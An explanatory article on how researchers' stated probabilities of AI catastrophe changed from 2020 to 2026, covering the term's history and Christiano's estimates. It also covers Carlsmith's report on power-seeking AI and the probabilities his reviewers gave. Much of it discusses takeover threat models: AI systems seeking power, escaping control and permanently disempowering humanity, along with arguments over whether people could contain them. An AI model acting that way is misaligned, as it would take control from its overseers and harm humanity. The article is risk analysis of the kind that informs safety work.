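# How prominent researchers' stated probabilities of AI catastrophe have changed, 2020–2026

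## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. "Doom" usually means human extinction or another outcome from which humanity could not recover, though many speakers leave it undefined. Since 2020, safety researchers, heads of AI companies and critics have publicly stated figures ranging from below 0.01% to above 99%. Several people have given more than one figure over the years, but a new figure does not necessarily mean a change of mind, because the two often refer to different things.

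### Probability without a track record

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person expects the event, given what that person knows and how they weigh it. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but no one can do the same for human extinction by AI. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, makes plain that a speaker who gives 20% does not mean that catastrophe has followed in 20% of comparable cases. Nor does the speaker mean that there is a 20% chance that catastrophe is already unavoidable, although the word "doom" suggests that.

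In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter explains the idea with a coin. Before the toss, most people give heads a probability of a half. He then tosses the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks for "your" probability of heads. Most people hesitate and say a half again. The result is now fixed, so the half describes only the listener's ignorance, and Spiegelhalter, who has looked, could answer 0 or 1. Two people can therefore hold different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. Outside a few settings such as dice, lottery balls and genetics, he thinks all the probabilities people use in practice are personal judgments of this sort.

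A personal probability is not arbitrary. In 1926 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey showed that the laws of probability follow from a person's preferences among gambles. On that account, someone whose probability for an event is 20% thinks it fair to stake £1 on the event to win £4. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so here the bet only defines what the number means, but the laws of probability still apply. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so anyone who puts extinction at 20% and existential catastrophe at 10% over the same period has contradicted themselves.

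Testing such a figure against events is harder. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, proposed fixing vague predictions by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is of little use when the forecast is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that partly gets around this problem by having AI systems forecast disasters of various sizes, down to the loss of a thousand lives. People can observe the smaller disasters and learn from them. Some critics, including Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismiss stated probabilities of catastrophe altogether because no data support them.

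The argument for stating a number anyway is that words are less precise. When President Kennedy asked his military chiefs in 1961 to appraise a CIA plan to invade Cuba, they gave it a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached him described this as "a fair chance". The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed. Scott Alexander makes the same complaint about "unlikely" in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. The word covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars, though a space agency might well act differently on each.

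### The history of the term

The earliest known use of p(doom) is a sceptical comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that later became a centre of debate on AI risk. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the end of the world in general. His examples included the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given a probability of 0.5 in a book on the dangers of the century. Tyler suspected that people who want to raise the alarm or attract attention have reasons to give high estimates. In 2010 he used the term again, this time about AI, to criticise an organisation that raised money to prevent an AI catastrophe. The next known use was by the safety researcher Rohin Shah in late 2021, in a published series of conversations about AI risk.

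It is less clear who spread the term. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, which relays a 2023 New York Times account, names a Boston programmer as the first user and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the person who made the term popular. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known pessimists about AI, objects to its use. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping at parties their invented dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and that they had then started swapping p(doom) instead. He compared the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. Another writer replied that the habit had grown out of Yudkowsky's own 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's chances in terms of odds. Yudkowsky answered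 that the post had never given an absolute number. Shah used the term some months before that post.

The press began using the term p(doom) in 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about the technology. Reporters began asking researchers for their estimates, and by December The New York Times was explaining the term to its business readers.

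General news coverage followed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post had more than 110 million views. Coverage grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the probability of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. By 23 September, Harford was calling the term "suddenly mainstream".

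Axios also described a gap in how people hear such a number. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside may think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, which almost nobody would board. The gap is narrower than it looks, because a person who sincerely holds either figure expects disaster to the same degree. But engineers would base the figure for the plane on tests and crash records, while researchers base the figure for AI on judgment, so other people are not obliged to accept it.

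### Event, time span, condition and deference

Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), objected to the term because it can refer to so many things. He listed the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that people die soon after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work), and the chance that they die soon after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task). He guessed that there were about ten more meanings. To compare two figures, readers need to know the event, time span and condition each refers to, and whether the speaker deferred to other people's opinions.

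The most confusion comes from which event the probability refers to. Besides extinction and existential catastrophe, "doom" may mean AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people survive. A commenter under King's post illustrated the problem with an invented conversation. Alice and Bob both expect AI to take power away from humans, and neither thinks it likely to kill them. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and gives 90%. Bob counts only the killing, gives 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks a loss of power unlikely, when he actually thinks it nearly certain and accepts it, so they never discuss whether it is acceptable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids this ambiguity in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by stating at the outset that he means only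 extinction caused by AI.

The probability of a catastrophe can only rise or stay the same as the time span gets longer. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 3% chance by 2035 and a 15% chance by 2100. A list that prints only one of these numbers will make her look either calm or alarmed. Similarly, the AI forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Some speakers set no time limit. According to King, the podcast host Lex Fridman uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills everyone. Time spans also change when other people report them. In the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger's "within the next decade" became "this decade", and Shendruk turned it into "by 2030", which shortens the time span from ten years to about four.

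A condition is anything the speaker assumes before giving the number. For example, a researcher might say 40% if companies build superintelligence with today's methods and, at the same time, 10% overall, because she expects governments to delay it until the methods improve. Statements in words can carry conditions too. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. That leaves open how likely he thinks they are to build it that way. Yudkowsky's first objection to p(doom) was that the danger depends on what people do about it, so he wants a probability for each course of action.

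Finally, a stated probability may or may not take other people's beliefs into account. EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief that a person forms without deferring to the beliefs of others. An all-things-considered view allows for such deference. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads him to 50%, but colleagues he respects have studied the same arguments and say 5%. He may honestly tell one interviewer 50%, his independent impression, and another 20%, his all-things-considered view. If many people have already moved towards each other's figures, averaging those figures counts the same opinions more than once, and the group seems to agree more than it would if each member gave an independent impression. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* uses "all-things-considered" differently, to mean an overall probability as opposed to a conditional one, and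 doesn't mention deference.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

A conditional estimate and an unconditional one are linked by a multiplication. If the catastrophe in question requires superintelligence, then over any given time span:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(catastrophe, if it is built)

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 20% chance of catastrophe by then if one does, has an unconditional estimate of 10% (0.5 × 0.2). If rapid technical progress later leads them to raise the first probability to 80%, their unconditional estimate rises to 16%, even though they think superintelligence is exactly as dangerous as before. A journalist who compares the old conditional 20% with the new unconditional 16% could wrongly report that this person has become more hopeful, when their unconditional estimate has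 risen from 10% to 16%.

This product leaves out any catastrophe caused by AI systems short of superintelligence, for instance by helping someone engineer a pathogen, so a second product has to be added. If the person in the example gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance in the half of cases where no one builds superintelligence, the total rises from 10% to 11%.

People disagree about which condition a stated probability should assume. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, from the overall risk. One commenter objected that developers will no longer be using present techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the danger, and that readers would mistake it for a forecast of what is likely to happen. That possible misreading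 is a reason to print the condition next to the number.

### Like-for-like pairs and the size of a change

A change of mind shows most clearly in a like-for-like pair, meaning two dated statements by one person about the same event, time span and condition. For example, someone might have said in 2022 that extinction by AI before 2100 had a 10% chance, and in 2026 that it had a 20% chance. If the 2026 statement had instead been a 20% chance that "things go very badly", we couldn't tell from the numbers whether the person's view had moved. If one statement is an independent impression and the other an all-things-considered view, the gap may reflect only deference to other people's views.

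Two estimates are harder to compare when their deadlines are rolling rather than fixed. "Within the next ten years" means by 2033 if someone says it in 2023, and by 2036 if they say it in 2026. The figure can rise between the two dates merely because the later window includes years when the speaker has always expected powerful AI to arrive.

When two stated probabilities are comparable, odds measure the change between them better than percentage points do. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A move from 10% to 20% therefore multiplies the odds by 2.25.

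| From | To | Change in percentage points | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 | 11 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 60 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 | 16 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 11 |

One reason to prefer odds is that they give a change the same size whether it is described in terms of doom or survival. Going from 10% to 20% doubles the probability of doom but reduces the probability of survival by only a ninth, from 90% to 80%. The odds of doom rise by a factor of 2.25, and the odds of survival fall by the same factor.

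The other reason concerns evidence. Philosophers commonly model a person's opinions as subjective probabilities and learning as updating them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating, is simplest in odds. It multiplies the old odds by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Going from 10% to 20% takes evidence 2.25 times likelier in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. Going from 20% to 80% takes evidence 16 times likelier, which is more than three independent pieces of evidence as strong as the first would supply. A commenter under King's post used the same scale when they called probability geometric rather than additive. If the odds are wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, an estimate of 10% has a range of roughly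 1% to 50%. Another commenter had supposed the range would be 0% to 100%.

Comparing odds also causes problems near 0% and 100%. If someone says 0%, their odds are zero, so any later figure above zero is an infinitely large proportional change. Rounding also has a large effect near the ends of the scale. Someone who says "about 1%" in one interview and "half a per cent" in the next has roughly halved their stated odds, but may not have meant to signal any change.

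## One person, several numbers: Paul Christiano's breakdown

In April 2023 Paul Christiano posted a list of probabilities for bad outcomes from AI, running from 7% to 46%. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He said he wrote the list largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he gave on a podcast.

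### The figures of April 2023

Christiano gave three totals and split each into parts. By "powerful AI" he meant AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
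| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% in some other way |

The three totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The 46% consists of 11% for a takeover in which most people die within ten years, 11% for a takeover in which they don't, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent damage. His suggested examples of other permanent damage were a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, and "driving ourselves crazy" during a period of very fast technological change. The remaining 54% may include some grim outcomes. One reader pointed out that a dictator might rule for a thousand years and then fall, which would be terrible but not irreversible.

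None of these figures is a probability of extinction. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half. He called the 9% an "additional extinction probability" when he included it in the 46%, but when a reader asked about this, he replied that he had been imprecise and had assumed that the probabilities of extinction and of most humans dying were very similar. Because extinction would require most humans to die, the figures imply only that his probability of extinction within ten years of powerful AI was at most 20%.

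The time spans are imprecise too. The takeover figure has no deadline, but it is included in full in a total that covers ten years. Christiano explained that he put almost all of the takeover risk within those ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. The ten years also start on an unknown date. In the 2023 podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel summarized his guest's timelines as a 15% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, so most of the danger in the April figures lay well beyond 2030.

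All the figures allow for efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano called them "all-things-considered estimates" for that reason, not necessarily because he had deferred to other people. Asked what would happen with no effort to avoid a takeover, he raised his 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build to about 50%. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely. He distrusted these conditional figures because companies would take some precautions merely to sell a working product, and it is hard to define "no effort". The reader who had raised the question put the chance of disaster above 95% if the precautions people took proved insufficient. Christiano thought this was a real disagreement. He had little idea how hard the problem would turn out to be, and arguments that takeover was the strong default had not persuaded him.

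He also warned readers that the numbers were unsteady. He wrote that they had "0.5 significant figures", meaning that even the first digit was doubtful, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything new. The odds at 66% are about four times the odds at 33%, so by his own account any later change in his figures smaller than that could be noise. He advised readers not to defer to him on the 15%, the only figure close to his day job, and to defer to him even less on the others.

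### From 15% to 50% in two months

In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander published a list of people's estimates that gave Christiano's as 10–20%. On 3 May Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) quoted Christiano as seeing "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values later listed him at 50%.

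Christiano gave two probabilities in a single interview, on the Bankless podcast in late April. He put the chance of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10–20%, and the chance of "doom" overall at 50%. Fortune printed both numbers in its article and put the lower one in the headline. Someone who read only the March list and the Wikipedia entry would wrongly conclude that he had gone from about 15% to 50%, a change that would multiply his odds by almost six and require very strong evidence.

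The April breakdown, already online by then, explains both numbers. The 10–20% roughly matches the 11% for a takeover that kills most people, and the 50% is close to the 46% for all irreversible damage. More than half of that 46% comes from outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. Followers of the debate were also confused. One experienced reader, whose own figure was 80–90%, told Christiano he had thought they disagreed more, because he had taken Christiano's number to be closer to 20% than to 50%.

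Christiano's 2019 estimate can't be compared directly with his 2023 probabilities. In an interview that year with AI Impacts, a research group, he guessed that failures to align AI, narrowly defined, reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. That is an average loss over all possible futures, which could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

### Two new figures in September 2026

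Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, on 9 September 2026. He also became a member of its Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. As in 2023, he said the numbers expressed subjective beliefs and did not come from a model.

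Christiano's numbers drew less attention than his other statements. Axios's article on the extinction debate that week gave percentages for four other people, but from Christiano it quoted only his conditional warning about superintelligence, with no number.

Christiano's estimate of the near-term danger rose sharply between 2023 and 2026, although he gave a figure of 15% in both years. The 2023 figure was for a takeover by human-built systems at any time, while the 2026 figure was for loss of control in just the three years to September 2029. If in 2023 he put the chance of advanced AI by 2030 at 15%, and the chance of takeover once it existed at 22%, his probability of a takeover by 2030 was about 3%. Going from 3% to 15% multiplies the odds by about five. This comparison is rough, because "loss of control" and "takeover" may not match exactly, and AI that arrives earlier may be more dangerous.

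### The lectures and interviews of November 2026

Two months later Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on three consecutive nights. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the text. Christiano began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the US military. He gave no percentage, saying there was no quantitative model or set of comparable cases to draw one from, and that someone might say 10%, 50% or 90%.

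Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he did not expect them to go that fast, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

Of Christiano's estimates, the coin flip and one from 2023 are the closest to being directly comparable. In 2023 he gave about 50% for a takeover by human-built systems if nobody tried to prevent one. The conditions are not identical, since people could race and still take a few precautions, and neither statement has a clear deadline. Still, his view of how dangerous unrestrained development would be seems to have changed little in three and a half years, while his view of how soon the danger might arrive has changed a great deal. In an interview quoted in part by the blogger thezvi in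 *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the most obvious way he had been wrong was that AI had moved far faster than he anticipated.

The newest figure comes from that interview, published on 16 November. In the transcript (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano described the danger of a takeover in the following twelve months as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down.

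| Date | Event | Time span | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | None stated | Expected efforts at prevention | 15% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | None stated | No effort to avoid it | About 50% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
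| 9 November 2026 | Takeover | None attached to the figure | AI built as fast as possible | "Coin flip" |
| 16 November 2026 | Takeover | One year | None | "More like" 10% than 1% |

Christiano's estimate may not have changed between September, when he gave 4%, and November, when he said "more like 10% than 1%". The November phrase compares two round numbers, and 4% arguably satisfies it, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% when measured in odds. The odds at 10% are about 2.7 times those at 4%, which are about four times those at 1%. Even if he did mean 10%, a rise from 4% in ten weeks is smaller than the day-to-day variation he described in 2023.

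Other evidence also suggests that his near-term estimate went up. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said in his second lecture that two months earlier he had given a 50% chance that AI research would keep accelerating, and that he now gave about two thirds, with low confidence. This roughly doubles the odds of one step on the way to a takeover. He told Patel he had changed his view because of AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic.

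The second of these is hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the pace of AI development there had very roughly doubled, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI's research, which had richer data, found only a small increase on a similar measure. The magazine quotes Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. It describes this timeline as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such risks to be a few years away.

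### What the headlines did to the figures

Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) turned the comparison into an estimate. "Next year" could also mean the calendar year 2027, whereas Christiano was talking about the following twelve months. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) kept the condition in its headline but gave the figure a three-year deadline, which the coin-flip remark in the lecture did not have. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduced the published lectures, first described the risk as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, but later in the same sentence spoke of driving it "down from 50%", as if that were the present level.

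Wells (2026) made the largest change, in a subheading of *Driverless* that has Christiano saying AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die, which is a ranking of causes. The most likely cause can have a probability far below 50% if every other cause is less likely. The remark does imply a minimum, because cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. For AI to be the more likely cause, a person's lifetime chance of dying in an AI accident would have to be above about 20%. At that level, cancer would account for a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. This minimum is for one person's death over a lifetime, so it isn't comparable to Christiano's 20% for most of humanity dying within ten years of powerful AI.

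## Many people, one question: Joe Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and he set out the question in enough detail that other people could answer it with their own numbers. His own answer was about 5%. The foundation collected reviews of the report, and the twelve reviewers who let it publish their answers gave probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

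### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith split the event into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The claims are about AI systems that he called APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced means that a system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategically aware means that it understands, reasonably accurately, what it would gain from having power over people.

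| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
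| 5. Their power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had the most doubt about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, which is all developers need. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than losing control of the world.

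The product of the six probabilities is a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for that. He also left out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to take power, and anything after 2070.

He also warned that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In 2021, his lowest figures for the premises gave about 0.1% and his highest gave about 40%. The version of the report posted in 2022 has about 1% at the low end.

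### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The event and the deadline had not changed, so the two figures are directly comparable, and his estimate had at least doubled in 13 months. He gave no reason for the change and no new probabilities for the premises.

Shorter timelines alone can't explain the revision. If Carlsmith had become certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070 and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, and the extra point or two for other scenarios would not have taken it above 10%. Only the third or the fifth premise could have produced the revision alone, by rising from 40% to about 78%. Smaller rises in several premises would also have been enough.

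In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. He now works for one of the companies whose technology he was assessing, which matters when interpreting any figure he has given since then.

### A much higher answer and a much lower one

Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest figure. He used a version of Carlsmith's argument from the report's appendix, which has three premises instead of six.

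| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

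Soares's shorter timelines account for the smallest part of the gap, and the last premise for the largest. He did not expect an AI system to do trillions of dollars of damage and then fail to take over, because he thought the range of ability in which a system could do that much damage but not take over was too narrow for people to hit in practice. If such a warning did come, he expected governments to waste it. He noted that even after Covid-19, they had not banned research that makes pathogens more dangerous. He thought 77% was, if anything, a little low, and that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected.

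Carlsmith replied that technologies usually improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and engineers needed years to build one that could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic. An AI system that was almost able to do something drastic might therefore appear well before one that could. But he found it plausible that a model ten times larger than the last could be dramatically more capable, which would leave little time to react. He also put some probability on alignment being easy, because systems might just do what their developers train them to do.

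The best-known case for a lower figure came from Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He later worked on safety at OpenAI, but at the time he called himself "less steeped in the AI debate". He dated his answers 10 August 2021 and said they reflected his views in July. He accepted Carlsmith's numbers for three premises and lowered the other three: APS systems by 2070 from 65% to 25%, permanent disempowerment from 40% to 20%, and disempowerment being a catastrophe from 95% to 50%. His overall estimate was about 0.5%, or about 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines.

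Aschenbrenner's main argument was that people would be able to stop a dangerous system. It would emerge among many other advanced AI systems, and its rivals would hold it in check. He compared it to China, which he saw as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, yet other countries still contain it. If an AI system started to take over, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and missiles could destroy data centres. He also thought that societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology, citing regulators' decision to halt a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects. He gave the last premise a lower probability because he thought people would give way only to systems with slightly wrong goals, such as maximising GDP, and because AI might have better values than humans.

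Carlsmith replied in the margins that no single human has ever taken over the world, and humans constantly compete with one another, yet chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humanity as a whole. Many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position without any one of them winning. Cutting off chips might not help either, because training takes most of the computing, and an already trained system could be dangerous with a small share of the world's computers.

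Aschenbrenner had also imagined a frightening incident that led countries to halt development while they worked on alignment. Carlsmith doubted that a system able to cause such an incident would be much less capable than one able to take over. Soares used the same argument against Carlsmith. The three men's estimates differ largely because they disagree about how likely a serious but survivable failure is to come first, and about what governments would then do.

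### Which premises separated the reviewers

The other ten reviewers were four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), two safety researchers (Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda), the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and two people who reviewed the report anonymously, an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team. The figures below are percentages, and the column numbers refer to Carlsmith's premises.

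| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 95 for 2 and 3 together | | 95 for 4 to 6 together | | | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
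| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Computer scientist | >99 | 50 | none | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

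The third premise most clearly separates reviewers with high overall estimates from those with low ones. Everyone whose overall figure was higher than Carlsmith's put it at 65% or more, while those below him who answered put it at 50% or less, except the software engineer, who expected warnings and corrections to prevent large-scale damage. The second premise explains little of the difference. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel had two of the lowest overall figures but gave it the same 80% as Carlsmith.

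Timelines explain some of the low totals. Wallace's total was 2%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, but Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070. If they are possible, his other figures imply a 17% chance of permanent disempowerment, about twice Carlsmith's 8%.

Thorstad's overall probability is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. He put the third at 0.1%, 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, and the fifth at 0.5%, 80 times lower. He wanted a stronger argument for the claim that systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power.

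The reviewers answered slightly different questions. Soares substituted his own, broader concept of dangerous AI for APS systems. Aschenbrenner counted mainly catastrophic cases under the fifth premise, so his probability for the sixth would have been lower if he had also counted milder ones. The computer scientist may have misread the sixth. The foundation added Lifland's review in 2022 and Levinstein's in 2023, so the answers also come from different times. But none of these differences is big enough to explain the gap between 0.4% and 77%.

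Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of prediction. By May 2023 their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, with an overall figure of 1%. They thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, with medians for the first three premises that multiply to 42%, against his 21%. But they expected people to cope with such systems, with medians for the last three that multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%.

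Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response but gave no new number. He found the superforecasters' written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and he did not know how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to skilled forecasters on it.

### The dispute over multiplying premises

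Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. The problem, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, is that the product keeps falling as people add steps to an argument and give each a moderate probability. Many people hesitate to go above 90%, and six premises at 90% multiply to 53%, so they can't reach a higher total however convinced they are. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when estimating later ones. Someone who supposes that AI has already done $1 trillion of damage should think less of the world's ability to control it, but may not make that adjustment.

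Soares and Lifland also thought Carlsmith should have listed what must go right for humanity to survive, rather than what must go wrong. In his version, humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails. Suppose instead that survival requires developers to solve alignment, every developer to use the solution, and governments to stop reckless latecomers. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance that all three succeed is 51%. The chance of catastrophe is then 49%, almost ten times Carlsmith's estimate, even though no step's probability is extreme.

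Carlsmith accepted that the method might introduce such biases, but replied that a direct estimate can hide the same chain of conditions, so giving up the breakdown would not solve the problem. He also reworked the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though this was a weak check because he had tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions. He then restated the premises positively, as the chances that things would be fine. In that version any one success is still enough for humanity to survive, so it does not answer Soares's objection.

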